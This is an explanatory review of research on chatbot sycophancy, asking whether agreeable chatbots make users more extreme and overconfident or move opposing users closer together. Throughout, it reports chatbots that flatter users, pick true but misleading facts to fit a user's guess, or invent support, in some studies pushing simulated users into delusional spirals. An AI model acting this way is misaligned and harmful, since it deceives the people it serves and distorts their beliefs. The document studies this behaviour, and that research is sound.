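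User feedback can change a chatbot's answers slowly, through model updates, or more quickly, through memory. A thumbs-up does not normally retrain the model on the spot, but it may contribute to a later update that changes the answers everyone gets. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its May 2025 account. Because updates apply to everyone, some faults are easier to reverse than on a feed, where each user's history and followed accounts differ. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Memory, however, differs from person to person. When a user mentions a political view and the software stores it, later answers may fit that view more closely. People on X who switched to the chronological feed kept the accounts they had followed under the ranked one. Similarly, a stored profile could continue to encourage agreement after a company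 had replaced the model that first wrote it.

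## The view that agreeable chatbots make users more extreme and more certain

If ratings and memory lead chatbots to agree with users, that agreement may change users' views. Researchers who worry about this expect users to become more certain when they are told they are right, and more extreme when they hear only arguments for their own side. Because an agreeable chatbot sides with both supporters and opponents of a position, it could drive the two groups apart without favouring either.

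### How much a chatbot's "yes" is worth

Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure that a claim is true and asks a chatbot, which answers "yes". How much surer the user should become depends on how likely the chatbot was to say "yes" if the claim were false:

new odds = old odds × P("yes" if true) / P("yes" if false)

The user starts with a belief of 60 per cent, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If the user thinks the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, its "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, raising them to 3.5, or a belief of 78 per cent. If the user knows that the chatbot always agrees, the belief should stay at 60 per cent, because the chatbot would have said "yes" whether or not the belief was true.

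Most users are somewhere in between. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot always agrees, and that otherwise it is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false. A "yes" therefore raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.85 / 0.65 = 1.96, and the user's belief in the claim from 60 to 66 per cent.

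The table continues the example for a user who keeps asking and keeps hearing "yes". It assumes that an honest chatbot would look at fresh evidence each time.

| "Yes" answers heard | User trusts the chatbot | User thinks there is an even chance it always agrees | User knows it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 78% | 66% | 60% |
| 2 | 89% | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 60% |
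| 10 | Over 99.9% | 61% | 60% |

The suspicious user's belief rises at first and then falls back. A chatbot that is right only 70 per cent of the time would rarely say "yes" ten times in a row, so the unbroken agreement suggests that the chatbot is flattering the user.

The trusting user has no such protection. If the chatbot in fact always agrees, five answers leave this user 99 per cent sure with no more evidence than before, because the user treats each answer as new evidence. Somebody who started out 60 per cent sure that the claim was *false* would end up 99 per cent sure that it was false. After one answer each, the two users' estimates of the chance that the claim is true would move from 60 and 40 per cent to 78 and 22 per cent.

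### Conversations about guns, abortion and immigration

Experiments suggest that people trust agreeable chatbots more than they should. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they could.

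*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments that researchers ran with a total of 3,285 Americans. In the first, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to validate the user's view in one group and to question it in another. A third group talked to GPT-4o without either instruction, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

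According to Iyer, the chatbot that validated people's views raised the extremity of their attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The chatbot that questioned their views lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group and, according to the preprint's abstract, also lowered certainty.

These changes are modest compared with the 9 points by which GPT-4o moved people when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to argue for a position. But many of those participants disagreed with the chatbot, whereas here it told everyone what they already thought. If supporters and opponents of gun control both became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. Average extremity can rise without the gap widening, though.

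The claim of overconfidence in the paper's title is based on how people rated themselves, not on their greater certainty about politics. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about politics is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent, so the increase in self-ratings was probably unjustified.

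The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested whether the effect on opinions came from the facts the chatbots supplied or from their validation. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while the others only validated or challenged the user. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its chatbot and leave the effect on opinions largely intact if the chatbot still chose facts to suit the user.

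In all these results, the chatbot was agreeable because the researchers had told it to be. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would. In another experiment, according to the abstract reprinted by Human Progress, a sycophantic model's advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Rathje and colleagues therefore show what a strongly agreeable chatbot can do in one conversation, but they don't show how ordinary chatbots were affecting political opinion in 2025.

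### Telling people they were in the right

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends, partners and colleagues, and the chatbot gets only their side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They reported in the original March 2026 article, which *Science* corrected in April, that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

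That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a percentage increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the chart puts the models' average 48 above that. If the 48 is in percentage points, the models endorsed the action about 87 per cent of the time; if it is a percentage increase, they did so only 58 per cent of the time. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which matches the headline figure.

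The researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. If the typical model endorsed 87 per cent of those, it endorsed about a quarter of all the actions people asked about, and most of its other replies took no clear side. The human endorsement rate of zero for the Reddit posts follows from how the researchers selected the posts, though they report similar conclusions when they used paid raters instead of the forum's verdicts.

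They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after agreement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

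| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single reply or conversation. Neither the tone nor the supposed source of the reply made a significant difference to either outcome, although people trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, which fits the example of the trusting user. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreement.

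Feeling in the right is close to what Petrocelli and colleagues call correctness, the sense that one's view is the right one. In the imagined disputes, this feeling could be judged at least roughly, because Reddit users had agreed that the person was at fault. There was no such verdict on participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

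### Agreement compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so their results combine the effects of being supported and being criticised. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreement raised extremity by 2.68 points and disagreement lowered it by 2.28. Without a control group, they would have found a difference of nearly 5 points and could not have known that almost half of it came from disagreement.

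For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by having GPT-4o write answers and then removing any validating language in a second step. In one experiment, 1,099 people used either an agreeable chatbot or the neutral one to think through conflicts. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less able to see that person's point of view.

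This suggests that criticism may explain much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming somebody else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. But they left out a neutral condition because, in their tests, people often took a neutral reply as quiet approval. If somebody describes ignoring a friend's calls and the chatbot only offers advice on what to do next, it has not objected to what they did. Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one would therefore understate the effect of agreement.

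The right comparison depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. An agreeable chatbot replaces criticism for someone who would have asked a blunt friend, and the large effects may apply to them, but it takes no criticism away from someone who would have asked nobody.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them or telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that it only has to choose examples that fit what the user already thinks. They tested this with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

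Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". If the chatbot then shows 8-10-12, the sequence fits both the guess and the true rule, so it can't reveal the mistake. It may still seem like strong evidence for the guess. There are 125,000 possible sequences of three even numbers from 2 to 100 if repeats are allowed, and only 48 of them go up by two each time. A user who thinks the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule should therefore multiply the odds of the narrow guess by about 2,600. The reasoning is sound, but the chatbot chose the sequence because of the guess, so the sequence isn't evidence that the guess is right.

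Batista and Griffiths show that a whole population of such users can become nearly certain without their average belief moving any closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people are each 60 per cent sure of explanation A and 40 per cent sure of B. Each tells a chatbot one of the two, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, so about 60 say A and 40 say B. The chatbot then gives each person the kind of evidence they would see if what they said were true. As the evidence accumulates, the first group becomes almost certain of A and the second of B. The average belief in A is still about 60 per cent, whichever explanation is correct. If the evidence were drawn from the world instead, all 100 would approach the truth.

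In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, and the groups differed in how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
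| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A chatbot with no instruction to agree had much the same effects as one told to confirm people's guesses. In the political experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o without instructions did not make people more extreme. The models and tasks differed, and a chatbot asked to help with a guess may treat this as a request for supporting examples.

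People who talked to the uninstructed chatbot ended up badly overconfident. The random group's confidence fell by 57 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. Everyone saw the same first sequence, so the uninstructed group probably started about as high and finished above 60, though only 6 per cent of its members had found the rule.

People who saw random sequences found the rule about twice as often as those whose chatbot tried to contradict them. A chatbot that always disagrees still chooses its evidence based on what the user thinks, while the random sequences did not depend on it. Flattery may matter less than the choice of examples. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of the group found the rule. This fits the finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made political views more extreme.

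The puzzle took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, whereas people hold political beliefs more firmly and have other sources of information about them. The random group also lost the most participants. About 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, which makes the fall of 57 points less certain.

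### How a rational user could spiral

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen even to an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who revises every belief exactly as the laws of probability require.

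In their model, a user starts out undecided about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells the user about one. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent something. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted the users who at some point became at least 99 per cent sure that the claim was false.

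Users who trusted an impartial chatbot almost never became delusional. Half of those who trusted an always sycophantic one did, because it confirmed whichever side they happened to voice first. Even one sycophantic reply in ten led to significantly more delusions than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage than one that made things up to please users, so false information was only part of the problem.

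Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the effect but did not remove it. Both facts point to the truth in 36 per cent of rounds (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64 per cent, a sycophantic chatbot can support a user's false view with a true but misleading fact. An impartial chatbot would mention a misleading fact only 40 per cent of the time. When the user voices the true view, the sycophantic chatbot mentions a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

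For an undecided user, who voices each view half the time, these average 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if the user happens to hear three more misleading facts than facts that point to the truth, their belief in the falsehood rises to 77 per cent. They then voice it about three quarters of the time, which raises the chance that the next fact is misleading to 53 per cent. From then on, even though the chatbot tells them only true facts, it tends to push them further into the error.

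Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that chatbots can be sycophantic and try to work out how sycophantic theirs is. Far fewer of these users spiralled. Their risk was above the baseline when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies, but it declined at higher rates of sycophancy because users noticed the pattern. Sycophancy was harder for them to detect, and misled them more, when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up.

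Probability theory limits how often this can happen to informed users. If people start out undecided and know how common each kind of chatbot is, no more than about one in a hundred of them, across all those chatbots, can ever become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. The large effects in the simulation therefore come from "ideal" users who reason correctly but wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. Small rates can still matter, and Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

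Real users may do better or worse than those in the model. The simulated users have no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult, and they treat every reply as new evidence. Real people can also tire of a subject or leave. But they don't reason perfectly, and some like the agreement even when they notice it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral into delusion.

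The researchers' rough estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time comes from the test that found sycophancy in 58 per cent of interactions. That test measured how readily models changed their answers when users objected. Batista and Griffiths note that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please the user, so the simulation shows how spiralling could arise but cannot estimate how common it is.

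### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In the models, the effects of agreement build up over many exchanges, but most experiments end after one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in early 2026, randomly assigning them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

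Contrary to the models' predictions, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not become more certain of their views over the three weeks. After their conversations, they were more certain than people who used the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. There was also no significant effect on intellectual humility. The conversations may still have given people some confidence about what to do. In a separate experiment with 391 people, those who discussed a problem with the agreeable chatbot rated it 0.39 SD higher than the neutral one for providing confidence and clarity about their next steps.

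The agreeable chatbot also did not significantly raise how highly people rated themselves relative to the average person. The estimate was 0.06 SD, with a confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.17 calculated from the p-value, so a large effect is unlikely. Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect, but they measured it straight after a conversation about politics, and the effect might fade within days.

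People who used the agreeable chatbot were, however, less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. If friends are the ones who tell people when they are wrong, these changes could affect overconfidence more in the long run than anything the chatbot says, but the three-week study was too short to test this.

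The study would also have tested the worry about polarisation more closely if the chatbot had kept a memory between conversations and participants had talked about politics instead of their own lives. Without that memory, it could not use the kind of stored user profile that made several models more sycophantic. The rise of 2.68 points in political extremity was measured right after a single conversation. Among people whom GPT-4o had persuaded to take a new position, well over half of the change had disappeared a month later. Opinions that a chatbot reinforces might last longer, either because the user already held them or because the next conversation renews them before they fade. No experiment has yet tracked the political views of supporters and opponents over months of use to see whether the gap between them grows.

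## The view that chatbot advice brings opposed users closer together

A chatbot can flatter two people who disagree and still give them much of the same information. If the information affects them more than the flattery does, they will end up closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann report a result like this from an experiment in which 1,510 American adults made decisions with or without a chatbot's advice.

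### Thirty decisions with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from other economists' research, so they could not pick tasks that favoured a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and how much tax somebody owes on $50,000. In 24 of the tasks, real money could depend on the decision.

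Each person did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and received the person's leaning in the opening message. The more sycophantic chatbot differed only in having an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

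Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so about 62 of every 100 arguments were supportive. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figure was 77.

Among people who had no chat, those leaning towards the higher option chose 1.03 SD higher on average than those leaning towards the lower one. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about a fifth smaller, at 0.81 SD. After a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, it was 1.00 SD, which was not significantly different from no chat. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence but did not push choices further apart than they were without a chat.

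The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. The gap widened significantly in only one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee. If the chatbot had no effect, about three of the 30 tasks would show a significant change in either direction by chance.

The 0.22 SD figure probably overstates the convergence somewhat. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating chooses to cooperate, almost any change of mind in that group will narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the convergence across all tasks fell to about 0.13 SD.

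Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive users' choices apart. The survey had asked them about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made them expect more harm from it. Most of the few who predicted convergence also expected more flattery to increase it, perhaps because they thought users would recoil from obvious flattery. Only 2.4 per cent correctly predicted both that choices would converge and that extra sycophancy would reduce the convergence.

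### How users could discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people expect chatbots to flatter them and correct for it. In their model, a user's final choice is a weighted average of two numbers:

final choice = (1 − w) × starting view + w × (advice with the expected flattery removed)

Here w is the weight the user gives to the advice. Suppose one person initially wants to put $700 of the $1,000 into the stock fund and another wants to put in $300. The chatbot's information points to $500, but it tilts its advice by $100 towards each user, so it recommends $600 to the first and $400 to the second. If both users expect this, they correct for the tilt and treat the advice as $500. With w equal to one quarter, they end up at $650 and $350, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $300.

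The table shows what happens when users misjudge the flattery.

| Flattery users expect | Actual flattery | Advice as users read it | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $500 and $500 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| None | $100 | $600 and $400 | $675 and $325 | $350 |
| $100 | $300 | $700 and $300 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $100 | $400 | $800 and $200 | $725 and $275 | $450 |

The change in the gap equals w × (2 × unexpected flattery − original gap), so choices move apart only if the unexpected flattery is more than half the original gap, here $200. The third row resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot, which left choices roughly where they would have been without it.

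Unlike the "yes" of a chatbot that always agrees, the advice in this model also depends on the chatbot's information, which remains after the user subtracts the tilt.

Several results suggest that information drives the convergence. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so extra time to think does not seem to explain it. But these are correlations, and participants influenced what the chatbot talked about.

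There is less support for the idea that users correct for flattery. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 SD after talking to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.10 SD for less frequent users. The researchers suggest that inexperienced users underestimate the flattery. Their model predicts that such users should also converge less, or even diverge, with the more sycophantic chatbot, but the change with that chatbot was about 0.03 SD in both groups. The results may fit better with the explanation that frequent users give AI advice more weight. These users also rated the conversations as more useful, and giving advice more weight makes no difference when it pulls the two sides neither together nor apart. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

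The model also assumes that both users are looking for the same best answer. That is reasonable for a tax bill, but two people who value generosity differently have no obvious reason to converge on how much to give away. Some of the convergence may instead happen because chatbots tend to suggest compromises. In one conversation that the researchers quote, a participant leaned towards contributing little to a shared fund. The ordinary chatbot suggested 40 to 50 per cent as a "middle-ground option", and the participant contributed $1.61 out of $3. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which advised them to trust their instincts, and contributed nothing. If chatbots often recommend a middle option, people will converge even when the chatbot has no information that they lack.

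### Surer, but not necessarily overconfident

After each decision, participants said how certain they were that their decision was close to the best one, and how certain they were that the best choice was above a fixed threshold, such as $1.50 in the task of giving money to a stranger. The table compares each chatbot with no chat.

| Change compared with no chat, in SD | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
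|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the higher option is right | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy in tasks with a correct answer | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Certainty in tasks with a correct answer | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Certainty in other tasks | 0.13 | 0.20 |

People became more certain of their decisions after talking to either chatbot. Their accuracy also improved in the seven tasks with a correct answer, so some of the extra certainty was justified. But the table does not show whether certainty rose too much, because each row is measured in standard deviations of its own outcome. A rise of 0.16 SD in certainty and one of 0.12 SD in accuracy are in different units, so the difference between them is meaningless.

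Overconfidence grew only if average certainty rose by more percentage points than the share of answers close enough to the correct one did. Conlon and Schwardmann collected the answers needed for this comparison in their experiment.

The more sycophantic chatbot gives more reason to suspect overconfidence. It stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often than the ordinary one, yet people became at least as certain. Its benefit for accuracy is also doubtful, because the estimate fell to 0.04 SD and was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks. However, the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots was not significant at the 5 per cent level. In the other tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty significantly more than the ordinary one did, but those tasks have no correct answers, so they can't show whether people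 were overconfident.

The more sycophantic chatbot also drove the two sides apart in their confidence. People who leaned towards the higher option became surer that it was right, and those who leaned towards the lower option seem to have become surer of theirs. Their choices did not diverge, so an experimenter who recorded only choices would have concluded that the extra flattery had no effect compared with no chat. Of the results in this experiment, this one best supports the worry that agreeable chatbots harden people's views.

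### A simulation of political conversations

Few of these tasks were political. In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that chatbots also moderate political views. He found that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

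According to the news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had chatbots discuss them with software-simulated users rather than real people. Half of the simulated users had a political persona based on real respondents' beliefs, and the other half gave no background. He matched simulated users to chatbots using survey data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

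In a critical article for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch describes how the analysis then calculated each user's new opinion:

new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If that is right, the formula produces much of the convergence. Suppose two users are at 10 and 90 on a 0 to 100 scale, and a chatbot answers 45 to both. Each moves a fifth of the way towards that answer, to 17 and 81, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 to 64. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot answered 0 or 100, because any shared answer brings the users closer together. It would grow only if the chatbot's answers to the two users were further apart than the users themselves.

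The simulation therefore tests what chatbots tell people, but assumes how people respond. It still provides some evidence against the fear that chatbots will offer users something more extreme if they know their politics. Rosen-Birch points out that the 20 per cent weight has little basis, because the experiment cited for it used chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, and it did not find a shift that large for everyone. UnHerd's further complaint that the analysis ignored sycophancy seems mistaken, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the results hold after accounting for it.

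Using different chatbots could also separate some users. If Grok's answer is 60 and ChatGPT's is 40, two moderates who both start at 50 and use different chatbots will end up at 52 and 48. So hardliners could become more moderate while moderates drift slightly apart, especially if each party's supporters prefer their own chatbot.

What counts as extreme also depends on the survey. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey data exaggerated the differences between the parties' voters, and that the position at the far left was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement "away from the extremes" is movement from one mainstream position to another. The post also objects that a steady pull towards expert opinion would marginalise unusual views, some of which turn out to be right. This objection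 is stronger for policy than for factual claims. Burn-Murdoch found, for example, that chatbots almost never endorse a link between vaccines and autism. People who give up such a false belief become more accurate as well as closer to everyone else.

As Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes, Burn-Murdoch took the idea that chatbots are "technocratising" from an essay by Dan Williams. In a passage quoted by From Arse to Elbow, Williams explains that chatbots might succeed where experts fail because people often find experts condescending, whereas a chatbot can give the same information without threatening anyone's status. This could make people more willing to listen, but a simulation without people cannot test whether it does.

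### Ordinary chatbots and instructed ones

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from studying different chatbots. The clearest evidence that chatbots make political views more extreme comes from Rathje and colleagues, who told chatbots to agree with users. They found no significant effect of this kind with ordinary GPT-4o. The main exception is the number puzzle in which Batista and Griffiths found that a chatbot without special instructions left people overconfident. In that study, the chatbot also supplied the evidence and could choose examples that fitted the user's guess, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had read a full description of the task before chatting.

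Instructions can make a chatbot push people in either direction, though not every model complies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of the conspiracy research with 3,996 participants, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Experiments with instructed chatbots therefore show what a company or campaign could build, but not necessarily what most users encounter.

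Conlon and Schwardmann checked how typical their chatbots were by sending the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the instructed one. The convergence is therefore unlikely to have come from an unusually frank chatbot.

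However, the comparison covered only each model's first reply to a new user. Other researchers have found that many models agree with users more after a long argument or when they have a stored profile of the user. A chatbot that someone has used for a year might behave more like the instructed version. Researchers could test this by randomly switching memory on or off in people's own accounts for several months, then comparing how far apart users who started on opposite sides are in each group.

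### Practical choices and political attitudes

An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, from May 2026, called the result depolarisation. The October version calls it convergence, which is more accurate because the two sides in most tasks are not political camps. In the most political task, participants were asked whether they would support a bill that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10 per cent inflation. The researchers described the bill as bipartisan, so participants had no party position to defend.

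The evidence for convergence is weakest in the eight tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann class as moral, which include this bill, giving money away, and public spending on a disease. Choices in these tasks converged by 0.07 SD, but the margin of error runs from 0.21 SD of convergence to 0.07 SD of divergence, so the moral tasks on their own do not show that a chatbot brings people together. Choices in the other tasks converged by 0.16 SD, though the researchers emphasise that the two figures do not differ significantly. They also acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when the topic is tied to people's identity.

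The experiments on political attitudes have a different weakness. People can easily move a slider further towards "strongly support" after a pleasant conversation, but they may not act any differently. An experiment could address both problems by recruiting supporters and opponents of gun control and assigning them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a sycophantic one. Participants would rate their support, then divide a real bonus between campaign groups on the two sides. If ratings moved apart but donations did not, the chatbot would have affected what people said more than what they were willing to pay for.

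### What people would do without the chatbot

The conclusion drawn from Conlon and Schwardmann's data depends heavily on which groups are compared. The choices of people who used the more sycophantic chatbot were 0.18 SD further apart than those of people who used the ordinary one. If the researchers had compared only these two groups, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. Comparing both with a third group, who used no chatbot, shows that the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together and the more sycophantic one mostly did not.

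Comparing two kinds of chatbot reply, as Cheng and colleagues do, can help a company decide how agreeable its product should be, but it does not show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group shows this, but only for people who would otherwise have decided alone.

Outside an experiment, many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have turned to a search engine, a friend or a social media feed. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that chatbots will moderate opinion among people who use them instead of scrolling through a feed. He reasons that feeds reward engagement, while AI companies build for business customers, such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers. He cites a Pew survey in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily and 42 per cent used them to search for information.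 The survey figures measure how many people use chatbots, but not what they would have used instead. Researchers could test his claim by randomly assigning people with a political question to a chatbot, a search engine, a feed or a conversation with a friend, and comparing how far apart the two sides are afterwards.

### Whether users want more agreement

If users reward flattery, competition could push companies towards the more sycophantic chatbot, and the convergence would largely disappear. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference was significant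 only at the 10 per cent level.

The two findings are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. They may dislike a chatbot that argues with everything they say, but find one that praises every idea less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to the level of agreement users prefer. They also found no sign that people sought advice mainly where it brought choices together less. Choices converged by 0.20 SD both in tasks where people had wanted a chat and in tasks where they had not.

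But these participants were solving short problems, often for money. They were more likely to want a chatbot's help when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral decisions. Someone who has just quarrelled with a relative about politics may want reassurance and judge a chatbot by how well it provides it. Users who tested OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o liked it, but the company withdrew it days after release for being too sycophantic.

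A better test would give people a chatbot with a control for how much it challenges them, like the sliders that Liu, Shivaram and colleagues added to a news recommender. Researchers could record the settings people chose over several months, separately for practical and political conversations, and note who stopped using the chatbot. If people on both sides gradually moved the control towards agreement when they discussed politics, companies would have a commercial reason to supply the kind of chatbot that leaves opponents as far apart as before and surer that they are right.
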